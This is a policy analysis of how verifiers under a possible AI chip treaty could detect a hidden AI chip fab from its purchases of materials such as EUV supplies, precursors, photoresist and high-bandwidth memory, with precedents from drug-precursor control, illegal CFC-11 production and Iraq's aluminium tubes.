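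A *pellicle* is a membrane that keeps dust off a mask. EUV light gradually damages it, so a plant that processes more wafers uses more pellicles. If each pellicle lasts for 10,000 wafers, the smaller plant would need about 70 a year and the larger one about 240. A verifier could count blanks and pellicles individually, just as it could count machines.

### New films and metals

Leading-edge transistors have films a few atoms thick on the sides of fins and trenches. Fabs make many of these films by *atomic-layer deposition*. They let one reactive gas into the chamber, flush it out and let in another, so each cycle adds at most about one layer of molecules. The gases that supply the film's atoms are called *precursors*.

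Displays, solar cells and most MEMS devices don't need the hafnium precursors that chipmakers use for the insulator under a transistor's gate. But many 28 nm chips do, and memory makers use hafnium and zirconium compounds in DRAM capacitors. Solar manufacturers also use atomic-layer deposition, but mainly for aluminium oxide, which requires a different precursor.

Either plant would need very little hafnium. A 2 nm film of hafnium oxide on a 300 mm wafer weighs about 1.4 milligrams, or 4 milligrams if the fins triple the surface area. Even if 99% of the precursor is wasted, a wafer needs only about 0.6 grams of hafnium tetrachloride. The smaller plant would use about 23 kg a year and the larger one 75 kg.

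Chipmakers use silicon-germanium to make the newest transistors, those in chips at about 2 nm. In these *gate-all-around* transistors, the gate surrounds thin silicon sheets on every side. To make the sheets, a fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then removes the silicon-germanium with an etchant that leaves the silicon almost untouched.

Germane, the gas that supplies the germanium, is not very specific to leading-edge chips. Makers of radio chips use it, and logic makers have used silicon-germanium for two decades to speed up ordinary transistors. Three sacrificial layers, each 10 nm thick and a quarter germanium, would take about 0.3 grams of germane per wafer, assuming 99% of the gas is wasted. That is 12 kg a year for the smaller plant and 40 kg for the larger.

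The selective etchant is a much better indicator, because older chips have no such layers to remove. If the industry starts 150,000 gate-all-around wafers a month, which is a guess, the two plants would use 2% and 7% as much etchant as the rest of the industry. But some etchants are mixtures of common chemicals, so a verifier would have to look for the finished formulation or the dedicated etching machine. Memory makers are also developing DRAM with stacked layers of cells, which may need many more silicon-germanium layers per wafer than logic does.

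Fabs use cobalt, ruthenium and molybdenum in the finest wires and contacts. Copper conducts well in wide wires, but in very narrow ones electrons scatter off the sides, and the barrier that stops copper from leaking into the insulator takes up much of the space. Fabs therefore line or cap the copper with cobalt or ruthenium, and replace some of the tungsten in contacts with cobalt or molybdenum. Older chips don't need these metals because their wires are wider.

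The metals are in common use. Batteries take most of the world's cobalt, steelmakers take most of its molybdenum, and manufacturers put ruthenium in hard disks and electrical parts. Ten ruthenium liners, each 1.5 nm thick, would require only about 14 kg of metal a year for the smaller plant and 48 kg for the larger, assuming 90% is wasted. A verifier would learn more by tracking the volatile compounds that carry these metals into a deposition chamber, since few industries want them that pure. However, these compounds are becoming less specific to leading-edge chips, because makers of flash memory have begun to replace tungsten with molybdenum in the many conducting layers of each chip. They will probably become the largest buyers of molybdenum precursors.

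### Memory stacks and packages

High-bandwidth memory is more specific to AI chips than most fab materials are, because almost all of it goes into AI accelerators. The larger plant would use 7% of the 2026 supply. To detect that use in the market total, a verifier would need to estimate the total with an error of about 2%, which is ambitious but far less so than the accuracy needed for any gas. A plant that used ordinary memory would not appear in that total.

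Packaging materials are less helpful for detecting a hidden AI chip factory. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes. Its package uses Ajinomoto Build-up Film, an insulating film that AI accelerator packages also need, so phone production could hide an order of the film for AI chips. The package has no silicon interposer, because a phone processor does not need the bandwidth that an interposer provides. Interposers therefore distinguish AI chips from phone chips fairly well, although MEMS makers also use the deep etching that interposers require.

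### The legitimate buyers that remain

After a verifier excludes displays, solar cells, MEMS and legacy chips, most of the remaining background comes from advanced memory and from processors for phones and computers. TSMC's 3 nm smartphone production alone is 437,000 wafers a year, which is 12 times the smaller plant's output and almost four times the larger plant's. Intel also uses ASML's newest EUV machines for some laptop processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026).

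A verifier could not distinguish chips such as the Kirin 9030 from AI chips by the materials they consume, because their wafers go through nearly the same steps. The masks are more informative, because an 800 mm² AI die nearly fills the area that a scanner exposes at once, while about six dies the size of the Kirin 9030 (roughly 140 mm² each) would fit in that area.

Memory fabs account for a growing share of the legitimate purchases that could mask a diversion. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* reports that memory fabs accounted for 34% of ASML's system sales in 2025 and logic fabs for 66%. In the second quarter of 2026, memory's share was 49% and logic's was 51%, according to Statementdog's transcript. These figures include DUV machines, and one quarter can be unusual, but ASML expects sales to memory makers to grow by more than 75% over the whole year, compared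 with more than 25% for advanced logic.

Memory makers are replacing multi-patterning with single EUV exposures because it costs less. In the earlier estimate, raising the number of EUV exposures per memory wafer from three to six would lower the specificity of EUV supplies from 77% to 63%, even if logic production stayed the same. A verifier would therefore have to update any list of "AI-specific" inputs every year or two.

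### Advanced chips without EUV

A hidden fab might never buy the inputs most specific to leading-edge chips, because SMIC already makes advanced chips without EUV. SMIC began shipping 7 nm chips around 2022. Huawei's phones have used SMIC's second-generation process, N+2, since 2023 and its third, N+3, since late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), based on a teardown of the Kirin 9030, reports that N+3 is denser than N+2 but much less dense than commercial 5 nm processes.

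Ahmad and Wagner measured the same chip in more detail and found 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million on TSMC's N6, which uses EUV for several layers. N+3 also has conventional fins, so it needs no etchant for gate-all-around transistors. A factory that copied this process could make AI chips without EUV scanners, resists, mask blanks or pellicles, so verifiers who watched only those inputs would not detect it.

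Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. They estimate that a future N+4 process could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, also without EUV. The OECD treats EUV as a requirement at 5 nm and below, but that threshold reflects what is worthwhile for commercial fabs and may not apply to a government.

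High costs may not deter a secret programme either. According to *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026), SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng considers multi-patterning highly viable for specialised batches, although he accepts that it takes longer and costs much more. A hidden AI chip line would be such a case. Even records of immersion scanners may become less complete, as Lee reports that China is said to have begun mass-producing its own. However, an analyst Lee quotes questions whether Chinese firms can make them reliably and achieve competitive yields.

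The physical evidence for this is good but has one gap. In N+3's finest wires, Ahmad and Wagner found line widths that alternate in the way quadruple patterning would produce. They say their images can distinguish double from quadruple patterning but cannot show the wavelength of light used. The conclusion that SMIC used no EUV therefore also depends on export controls having kept EUV scanners out of China, and there is no publicly known case of one reaching the country.

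A phone chip is weaker evidence about AI chips, whose larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that N+3 had 0.5 defects per cm². Murphy's formula then gives a yield of 52% for 140 mm² phone dies, which is tolerable for an expensive phone, but only 6% for 800 mm² AI dies. At 6%, making a million working AI dies a year would take about 23,000 wafer starts a month, more than twice the larger reference plant's capacity. The true yield is probably better, because smaller dies or spare circuits would raise it and SMIC does make AI chips on its 7 nm processes.

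A 7 nm plant would also have to be larger because its chips are slower. Chips from N+3 seem to use a lot of power. Ahmad and Wagner found that an Apple low-power core delivers 20% more integer performance than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Apple's better design accounts for part of the gap. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of logic, which would require more processed silicon per finished chip.

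Monitoring EUV supplies would still be worthwhile because it would push a hidden fab towards a method that needs more wafers, machines and electricity, but it could not rule out such a fab.

### What multi-patterning consumes

A single immersion exposure can print lines about 80 nm apart. To halve that distance, a fab coats the printed lines with an even film and etches the film away from the flat surfaces, leaving thin walls, called *spacers*, on both sides of each line. It then removes the original lines and uses the spacers as the pattern. A second round halves the distance again. N+3 appears to turn lines 128 nm apart into fins 32 nm apart this way. Extra exposures then cut the lines to length.

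Ahmad and Wagner's measurements imply a rough count of at least eight spacer films per wafer, each requiring deposition and several etching steps. The fins and the lowest wires, 32.5 nm apart, need two rounds of spacers each. The gates and the next three wiring layers, between 38 and 57 nm apart, need one round each. On N+4, two more wiring layers would probably need a second round.

Eight silicon oxide spacer films, each 20 nm thick on a surface twice the wafer's area, weigh only about 50 milligrams. With 90–99% of the precursor wasted, the smaller plant would need roughly 40 to 400 kg a year and the larger one 130 to 1,300 kg. Memory makers buy the same types of precursor for multi-patterning. They also use a lot of etching gas, especially to cut deep holes through the layers of flash memory, so neither the precursor nor the gas would stand out in a national total.

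Photoresist for immersion tools is easier to interpret. A 7 nm-class wafer made without EUV needs about 50 immersion exposures, roughly four times as many as a 28 nm wafer. At 1 to 2 millilitres per exposure, the smaller plant would use 1,800 to 3,600 litres of resist a year and the larger one 6,000 to 12,000. If about 1,000 immersion scanners are in use worldwide, the plants would account for around 0.2% and 0.6% of their exposures. Those shares are too small to detect in market totals, but resist use per wafer can still reveal a change inside a single fab.

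The table below shows this test for three declared fabs where hidden AI wafers replace some declared wafers, keeping the total the same. Their sizes are those of an average mature-logic fab, a large new memory fab of the kind the OECD describes, and an average advanced-logic fab. The figure of 25 exposures for DRAM is an assumption.

| Declared production | Wafers per month | Normal immersion exposures per wafer | With 3,000 hidden wafers | With 10,000 hidden wafers |
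|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm logic | 20,900 | 12 | 17.5 (+45%) | 30.2 (+152%) |
| DRAM | 150,000 | 25 | 25.5 (+2%) | 26.7 (+7%) |
| 7 nm-class logic without EUV | 32,000 | 50 | 50 (no change) | 50 (no change) |

In the 28 nm fab, an inspector would almost certainly notice either hidden line, even with a 10% error. Immersion resist is a much better signal than total gas use, which would rise by only about 14% with the smaller line. Ordinary changes in production could still be mistaken for a hidden line. If a 40 nm wafer needs five immersion exposures, a fab that moved half its production from 40 nm to 28 nm would raise its average exposures per wafer by 70%. But no mixture of 28 nm and older chips should average more than about 12 exposures per wafer, so an average of 17.5 would need another explanation.

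The memory fab is far better cover. With a 5% error, an inspector would have about an 11% chance of noticing the smaller line and a 38% chance of noticing the larger one. A change of memory generation could easily have a bigger effect, since, according to ASML (2026), the newest generations need more of both immersion lithography and EUV. OECD figures also show that China has about six times as much capacity for common types of memory as for advanced logic.

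The number of wiring layers distinguishes logic from memory better than lithography does. N+3 has 14 layers of metal wiring, while a DRAM chip has about four. In the same memory fab, 3,000 hidden logic wafers would raise the average number of wiring layers by 5%, and 10,000 would raise it by 17%. With a 5% error, the chance of detection would be 26% for 3,000 wafers and 95% for 10,000.

Inspectors could estimate this average from polishing supplies, because a fab polishes the wafer after filling each copper layer. The weight of copper would be a less reliable guide because the thickest layers account for most of it, and the number of thick layers varies between designs, as Ahmad and Wagner's comparison of two phone chips illustrates. Copper-filled holes in high-bandwidth memory would also distort an estimate based on weight.

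Neither ratio reveals extra AI chip production at a fab that already makes advanced logic. Inspectors there would have to count wafers and check which masks the fab uses.

Masks may also be the best evidence in a legacy fab, because a 28 nm process has little use for the masks that cut spacer lines to length. Inspectors could learn what to look for from teardowns. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* documents N+3's complete mask set and the patterning method at each layer. Inspectors could use this to estimate how much resist and spacer film each wafer should need, without relying on the fab's account of its recipe. The estimate would be less accurate if the hidden fab had developed a different process.

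### Small quantities and old stocks

A fab may need so little of a highly specific input that one purchase lasts for years. Three years' supply for the smaller plant would be about 70 kg of hafnium precursor and 43 kg of ruthenium. If the owner bought them before a treaty took effect, later sales records would contain nothing unusual.

This objection is strong for metals, mask blanks and stable gases. It is weaker for photoresist, which usually expires within about six to twelve months even when refrigerated. It is also weaker for pellicles, which wear out, and scanners, which need parts and servicing. A plant without EUV would escape most of these checks, but it would have to reorder immersion resist for as long as it ran.

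Even a small diversion can be easy to detect when the customer's total use is also small. If a customer uses 100 kg a year, 20 kg missing would be obvious. Suppliers ship precursors in a small number of canisters, many of which customers return for refilling, so a verifier could track each canister instead of estimating a total. Samples sent to laboratories and residues in returned canisters would cause some accounting errors.

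Fast market growth makes stockpiling harder to recognise. A year's supply of EUV resist for the larger plant would add only about 1.5% to world demand, in a market that TECHCET expected to grow by 38% in 2025. Verifiers would want suppliers' delivery records from several years before the treaty, and an inventory of each known customer's stock when the treaty took effect.

### Ranking the inputs

The table ranks the main inputs by specificity. For high-bandwidth memory, specificity means the share that goes to AI accelerators. Most values are rough estimates. "By buyer" means an order would stand out only if it came from a company or site with no declared use for the input.

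| Input | Specificity | Other users | Share of demand, smaller and larger plant | Would it stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Nearly 100% | Some networking and scientific computing | 2% and 7% | By buyer; by volume for the larger plant with an error of about 2% |
| Selective silicon-germanium etchants | Nearly 100% | Research on stacked DRAM | 2% and 7% | By buyer, but only a gate-all-around plant needs them |
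| EUV scanners | About 75%, falling | Advanced DRAM | 2–3% and 6% of one year's output | Yes, outside declared EUV fabs |
| EUV photoresist | About 75%, falling | Advanced DRAM | 0.5% and 1.5% | By buyer |
| EUV mask blanks and pellicles | Probably 75% or more | Advanced DRAM | No public total; dozens of blanks, 70 and 240 pellicles a year | By buyer |
| Cobalt and ruthenium precursors | Perhaps over half | Some memory, research | At most about 0.3% and 1% | By buyer, if the process uses them |
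| Immersion photoresist | About a third | Memory, logic at 40 nm and below | 0.2% and 0.6% | In a 28 nm fab's account; rarely in a memory fab's |
| Hafnium and spacer-film precursors | Low to moderate | Memory, some 28 nm logic | Below 0.3% and 1% | Rarely |
| Molybdenum precursors | Low, falling | Flash memory | Well below 0.3% and 1% | No |
| 300 mm wafers | About 10% | All modern memory, much legacy production | 0.04% and 0.14% | Only in a plant's own account |

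## Three precedents from other dual-use goods

No treaty has yet monitored chip inputs, so the detection thresholds above are based on calculation rather than experience. But governments and scientists have searched for hidden production of other things by monitoring goods that also have ordinary uses. Three well-documented cases involve a chemical used to make heroin, a banned gas used in insulating foam, and aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy.

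### Acetic anhydride in a very large market

Manufacturers use acetic anhydride to make plastics, fibres and medicines, and heroin laboratories need it too. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the UN drug treaties, runs an online system in which exporting countries announce shipments of such chemicals in advance. Officials in the importing country can then check the buyer and object to the shipment. UN News (2026) reports that more than 190 countries and territories took part in 2025 and monitored over 34,000 planned shipments.

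According to INCB's *Precursors* (2025), exporting countries announced 2,239 shipments of acetic anhydride in the year to November 2024, totalling about 800 million litres. INCB estimates that Afghanistan's heroin laboratories needed between 12,000 and 67,000 litres of the chemical in 2023. Even the higher figure is less than a fifth of an average shipment.

That year was unusual because Afghan opium production had fallen by 95% after the Taliban banned poppy growing. The table estimates how much acetic anhydride was needed in 2022 by applying INCB's 2023 ratio of acetic anhydride to heroin. It compares the amounts needed in both years with the 0.8 billion litres of recent trade, using an assumed 5% false-alarm rate and 95% chance of detection.

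| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Afghan heroin production | 350–580 tonnes | 24–38 tonnes |
| Acetic anhydride needed | about 175,000–1,000,000 litres | 12,000–67,000 litres |
| Share of legal international trade | 0.02–0.13% | 0.002–0.008% |
| Error needed to detect the higher figure | 0.04% | 0.003% |
| Seizures worldwide | 25,593 litres | 23,695 litres |

The 2022 shares are close to the reference plants' 0.01–0.24% share of world NF₃ output. The true shares are smaller, because the trade figure leaves out acetic anhydride that never crosses a border. With a 5% error in predicted trade, the detection threshold for acetic anhydride would be about 130 million litres, more than a hundred times what Afghan laboratories needed in 2022.

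Most of the diverted chemical seems to have escaped notice. If Afghan laboratories got all they needed in 2022, worldwide seizures that year made up at most 13% of the combined amount that was seized or reached them. The estimate is rough, since laboratories may have stored opium instead of processing it, and some of the seized chemical was probably meant for other drugs or countries. As early as 2006, when Afghanistan supplied 92% of the world's opium, INCB complained that the country's neighbours had reported hardly any seizures for two years and that nobody had identified the sources of the smuggled chemical, according to UN News' *Afghanistan*.

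INCB's system checks buyers one shipment at a time rather than looking for missing litres in trade totals. These checks may be why INCB finds few attempts to divert acetic anhydride from international trade. Importing countries objected to 101 of the 2,239 shipments, mostly for administrative reasons. INCB reports that most known diversions now come from domestic trade and distribution, which advance notices of exports do not cover. In August 2024, for example, thieves took 27,000 litres in the Netherlands, and police recovered 15,000. The missing 12,000 litres would have met the lower estimate of Afghanistan's needs for 2023. A chip treaty that monitored only exports would likewise miss domestic sales.

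Traffickers can move large amounts of a chemical even when it has almost no legal market. Countries announced only 2 grams of legal trade in ANPP, an ingredient of the opioid fentanyl, during the year to November 2024, yet authorities seized more than 580 kg in 2023. Any large package of ANPP is suspicious once an officer opens it, but the trade records contained no sign that hundreds of kilograms were moving. INCB suspects that the suppliers were unregistered or worked in a "grey market" outside regulatory control. A chip input's high specificity would likewise be of little use if the hidden fab's supplier kept its sales out of the treaty's records.

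Traffickers also switch to chemicals that nobody is required to monitor. Governments reported 147 different chemicals through INCB's incident system in the year to November 2024, and fewer than 15% of them were under international control. A fab can't substitute materials nearly as freely, because changing one can mean redeveloping several process steps. But SMIC made a larger substitution when it found a way to make 7 nm chips without EUV.

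### CFC-11 when legal production was zero

Manufacturers used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam until scientists found that it destroys the ozone layer. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to end production by 2010, and they reported almost none after 2006. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators slowly leaks the gas, and still held about 1.4 million tonnes of it in 2008.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that someone was probably making it again. They used measurements from remote stations, where the air is well mixed, and a simple balance:

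emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

In 2016 the atmosphere held about 5.3 million tonnes of CFC-11, which survives for 57.5 years on average, so about 92,000 tonnes broke down that year. The total was falling by only about 23,000 tonnes a year, so by this rough calculation new emissions must have replaced the other 69,000. With a more careful model, Montzka and colleagues estimated emissions of 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2016, compared with 54,000 ± 3,000 for 2002–2012. The increase was 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year.

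That increase is slightly below the threshold used for the reference plants. Its signal-to-noise ratio is 2.6, which gives an 83% chance of detection with a 5% false-alarm rate. Atmospheric simulations also suggested that unusual air movements might account for up to half of the apparent increase. If they accounted for half, the chance of detection would fall to 37%.

Other evidence made the case much stronger. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%, as it would if a northern source had become stronger. At a station in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with industrial gases from eastern Asia, which it had not done before 2013. Other long-lived gases showed no comparable change, although the same winds carried them. Those gases served the same purpose as the unaffected quantity in the CUPED correction, letting the researchers separate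 a change in emissions from a change in the weather.

The researchers also had to rule out leaks from old foam. Old foam alone could explain the measurements only if the share of its stored gas leaking each year had doubled over 15 years and leaks had jumped after 2012. Demolishing old buildings should have raised emissions first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but American emissions were falling.

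Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) then searched closer to the source. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, they used stations downwind of China, in South Korea and Japan, and the kind of inverse modelling that others have used for NF₃. According to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, emissions from eastern China were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before, mainly from Shandong, Hebei and surrounding provinces. This accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. There were too few stations elsewhere to trace the rest.

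Atmospheric data could identify provinces but not factories. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, sent investigators to China in 2018 and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by foam makers, as it recalls in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. China cracked down on production, and *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) reports that emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level by 2019, at 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes.

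Scientists have since used the same approach to check the phase-out of CFC-12, a related gas once common in refrigerators. The phase-out seems to have worked. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, analysed 6,814 measurements taken at three Chinese stations in 2024. They estimate that China's emissions fell from 12,700 ± 2,200 tonnes in 2016 to 3,600 ± 800 tonnes in 2024. China accounted for 22.6% of world emissions that year, and nobody can yet assign the other 77.4% to particular countries.

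The CFC-12 work also shows how a false alarm could arise. Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, reported on an earlier study in which emissions calculated from measurements were more than eight times those in existing inventories. A treaty inspector might have taken that difference as proof of illegal production. Ma and colleagues built a new inventory that largely closes the gap, so most of it seems to have come from poor estimates of legal leaks.

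Illegal CFC-11 production was detectable largely because legal production should have been zero. The researchers had to predict only the leaks from old foam, which change slowly, and did not need to know how many factories were busy or how much gas each one bought. Legal NF₃ emissions amount to thousands of tonnes a year and are growing, so a similar test would be possible only in a country or region that declares no chip, display or NF₃ production.

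The larger reference plant would also emit at most 21 tonnes of NF₃ a year, about 1/600 of the rise in annual CFC-11 emissions. Foam makers release some CFC-11 during production, and the rest leaks out of the foam over decades.

Detection was slow even under good conditions. Emissions began to rise in 2013, but Montzka and colleagues didn't publish their finding until 2018, and researchers traced emissions to eastern China a year later. In a five-year delay like that, the smaller reference plant could make more than five million AI dies.

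The rise might also have begun earlier than the evidence can show. Scientists had expected atmospheric CFC-11 to fall faster after 2002 as less of the gas remained in old foam, but the decline stayed steady for a decade. Montzka and colleagues describe this as a gap in what is known about the gas's sources and losses. If unreported production was part of the reason, then the 2002–2012 baseline already included some illegal gas, and the real violation was larger than the 13,000 tonnes.

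### Iraq's aluminium tubes

The third case is a false alarm. *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003) reports that Iraq tried to buy more than 100,000 high-strength aluminium tubes, and foreign authorities seized a shipment in 2001. Strong, precise tubes can serve as the bodies of small artillery rockets or as rotors in gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

Most American intelligence agencies chose the first explanation. The CIA wrote in the *Key Judgments* of its public October 2002 paper that all intelligence experts agreed the tubes could be used for enrichment and that most believed this was their purpose. The same agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and analysts were afraid of missing another one.

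The argument was mainly about specifications. The tubes were 81 mm wide and 900 mm long, with walls 3.3 mm thick, and made of an alloy called 7075-T6 that is subject to nuclear export controls. Iraq demanded much tighter tolerances than seemed necessary for a cheap rocket. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, later compared the relevant drawings:

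| | Outer diameter | Inner diameter | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi rocket drawing, 1997 | 81.0 ± 0.2 mm | 74.4 mm, +0.1/−0.3 | 1,820 ± 150 g |
| Specification for imports after 2000 | 81.0 mm, +0/−0.1 | 74.4 mm, +0.1/−0 | 1,828 ± 30 g |
| Tubes made in Iraq, 2003 | 81.0 mm, +0.2/−0.1 | 74.4 mm, +0.2/−0 | not given |

The tubes' dimensions matched a rocket that Iraq had been making for years. The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories have the most expertise in centrifuges, pointed out at the time that Iraq had declared a stock of more than 65,000 such tubes to the UN in 1996. Its experts thought that neither the specifications nor the number of tubes fitted a centrifuge programme. Britain's Iraq Inquiry found that the tubes would have needed substantial re-engineering, including being shortened and having metal machined off the inside and outside. Anyone planning to machine the original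 surfaces away would not have needed such a fine finish on them.

Nuclear inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and correctly assessed the aluminum tubes within months. They first reported that the tubes were consistent with rockets and "would not be suitable for manufacturing centrifuges" without modification. They then concluded, before the invasion, that there was no indication Iraq had tried to import them for enrichment.

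The Iraq Survey Group agreed in 2004 that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. Engineers told it that a committee had tightened the tolerances in 2000 to make the rockets more accurate, partly by reducing differences in weight. Some changes had little technical basis. Committee members wanted to look effective, and a production engineer asked for walls twice as uniform as necessary because he feared being blamed for rejected parts. Iraq made its own tubes to looser tolerances in 2002, and they worked in flight tests.

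The analysts who found the specification excessive for a rocket were therefore partly right. They were wrong to treat the excess precision as evidence of a centrifuge, because cautious engineers and frightened managers also ask for more precision than a rocket needs. The Iraq Survey Group found some inconsistencies in the rocket explanation, including Iraq's continued search for high-precision tubes after its own tubes had passed their tests. It judged that these inconsistencies were not enough to show a nuclear purpose.

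An inspector can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, to decide how much weight to give an unusual order. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a legacy fab contains a hidden AI chip line, and the fab then orders wafers flatter than its declared chips need. If a fab with a hidden line is three times as likely to place that order as one without, the probability rises to 25%. If innocent fabs place such orders just as often out of caution, it stays at 10%. The inspector therefore has to find out how often innocent fabs order higher specifications than they need before treating such an order as suspicious.

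Quantities can help settle such a dispute. Iraq sought roughly ten times as many tubes as it would have needed to enrich uranium for one bomb a year, which counted against the nuclear explanation. A hidden fab would likewise need its inputs in fairly predictable proportions. An unexplained order for 100 tonnes of NF₃ would be less worrying if the buyer lacked matching quantities of wafers, photoresist and immersion exposures.

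### Market size, suppliers and traces

The table compares the three cases with three chip inputs. Figures for the chip inputs cover both reference plants.

| Good | Legitimate background | Hidden use or order | Known suppliers | What a verifier could measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acetic anhydride | 0.8 billion litres traded a year | 0.02–0.13% of trade in 2022 | Exporters in 28 countries and territories | Shipments and seizures |
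| CFC-11 | No legal production; leaks of about 54,000 tonnes a year | Emissions up by about 25% | No declared producers | Gas in the air |
| Aluminium tubes | More than 65,000 tubes declared in 1996 | More than 100,000 tubes sought | Foreign metal firms | Dimensions, drawings and rockets on site |
| NF₃ | 44,000 tonnes made in 2023 | 0.01–0.24% of output | Several large producers, many traders | Deliveries; emissions are too small |
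| 300 mm wafers | 89 million a year | 0.04–0.14% of shipments | Five firms with about 80% | Individual marked wafers |
| EUV scanners | About 65 a year | 2–6% of output | One | Serial numbers and service visits |

NF₃ resembles acetic anhydride in market size and the role of traders, so INCB's experience is a reason to doubt that verifiers could find a hidden fab from total gas sales. Legitimate demand for wafers is similarly large, but there are so few suppliers that a verifier could check buyers far more thoroughly than INCB can. EUV scanners are unlike any of the three precedents because one company makes, delivers and maintains every machine.

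The number of known suppliers is reassuring only if no others exist. Illegal CFC-11 came from undeclared producers, whose sales would not have appeared in an audit of registered chemical companies. A state could similarly make or purify some gases for its own hidden fab. EUV scanners would be much harder to make, and 300 mm wafers probably would be too, since suppliers need years to develop good wafers.

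Another difference is government cooperation. Most governments want to stop heroin production, and China acted against its foam makers once foreign scientists had exposed them. A hidden AI chip fab might belong to the government, which would also control the customs records, domestic suppliers and inspectors' visas. The CFC-11 measurements were valuable partly because the first stations to detect the rise were outside China. For chip inputs, the closest equivalent is foreign suppliers' records.

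## Ways to shrink the background, and their costs

The detection threshold is a fixed factor multiplied by the relative error r and the background demand B. A verifier who won't accept more false alarms or missed diversions can lower the threshold only by predicting demand more accurately, which reduces r, or by watching smaller accounts, which reduces B. Six measures could help.

| Measure | Data it needs | What it improves | Who pays most | How it could fail |
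|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier reports by grade and customer | Amount, grade, buyer and delivery address of every sale | B, by splitting a market into accounts | Suppliers and traders | Unreported resales, undeclared suppliers |
| Plant declarations checked against output | Stocks, gas use, area processed, recipes | B and r | Plants | An outdated or false recipe |
| Tracking of cylinders and containers | Identity and weight at filling, delivery and return | r, through better measurement and stock records | Gas and chemical suppliers | A tag follows the container, not its contents |
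| Checks of waste and exhaust treatment | Fluorine in waste, equipment logs | False alarms, by adding a second test | Plants and waste contractors | Other sources of fluorine |
| Inspection of legacy fabs able to convert | Tool lists, masks, wafer counts | r, by confirming what the fab makes | Fabs and the treaty's inspectorate | Too few visits, or too little access |
| Location checks on tools | Serial numbers, sites, service records | r, by replacing an estimate with a count | Toolmakers and tool owners | Tools in storage or from undeclared makers |

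### Following goods from supplier to customer

Al Ramiah and colleagues would make supplier declarations mandatory. Their model is the American rules on "conflict minerals", which trace tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold through company paperwork, outside audits and central registries. The comparison is imperfect because a chip treaty would require tracing where a gas went. A manufacturer can threaten to stop buying from a supplier who won't say where its metal came from, but suppliers have less power over their customers. Gas producers such as Peric also sell through traders, so the reports would have to cover every resale.

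A stricter option is a procurement channel like the one in the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran needed approval through the UN Security Council for a wide range of nuclear-related purchases abroad. Baker considers this channel the deal's one novel monitoring mechanism. If chip inputs had a similar channel, there would be no legal demand outside it, so an outside purchase of any size would be a violation. But every ordinary buyer would have to wait for approval, and a channel that covered only imports would miss domestic sales.

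Container tracking would make the accounts only slightly more accurate. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest barcodes or radio tags for physical parts, and gas suppliers could tag cylinders the same way and weigh them at filling and return. In the earlier illustration, where errors totaled 5.2%, removing all measurement error and unreported stocks would lower the total to 4.7%. Perfect knowledge of growth and early purchases would lower it to 3%.

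Large deliveries are easy to count even without tags. According to Semiconductor Digest, a typical display plant processing 120,000 large sheets of glass a month can need about 240 tonnes of nitrous oxide, and the largest trailer carries six tonnes. An inspector at the gate would therefore see about 40 trailers a month, but only the plant's own account can show what happens to the gas after a trailer is connected.

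### The NF₃ example at plant level

Semiconductor Digest's *The impact of consumer demand for cutting-edge display technology* reports that a typical large LCD factory can need more than 300 tonnes of chamber-cleaning gas a year, traditionally NF₃. This supports the earlier rough estimate of 43 grams per square metre, which implies about 340 tonnes a year for a factory processing 120,000 5.5 m² sheets a month.

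With national totals and a 5% error, the threshold for mainland China was at least 2,500 tonnes. Suppose that inspectors instead keep an account for each display plant and can predict its needs to within 2%. For a plant using 300 tonnes a year:

threshold = 3.29 × 0.02 × 300 ≈ 20 tonnes

The smaller reference plant would use 6 to 32 tonnes. If the whole amount came from this one display plant, inspectors would almost certainly notice 32 tonnes but would have only a 26% chance of noticing 6. Rearranging the formula gives the largest display plant at which a diversion still reaches the threshold:

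largest plant = diversion / (3.29 × 0.02)

| NF₃ diverted per year | Largest plant with 95% detection | Its monthly output in 5.5 m² sheets | Chance of detection at a 300-tonne plant | Chance at a 610-tonne plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tonnes (smaller plant, low estimate) | 91 tonnes | 32,000 | 26% | 12% |
| 21 tonnes (larger plant, low estimate) | 320 tonnes | 110,000 | 97% | 53% |
| 32 tonnes (smaller plant, high estimate) | 490 tonnes | 170,000 | over 99% | 84% |
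| 106 tonnes (larger plant, high estimate) | 1,600 tonnes | 570,000 | over 99% | over 99% |

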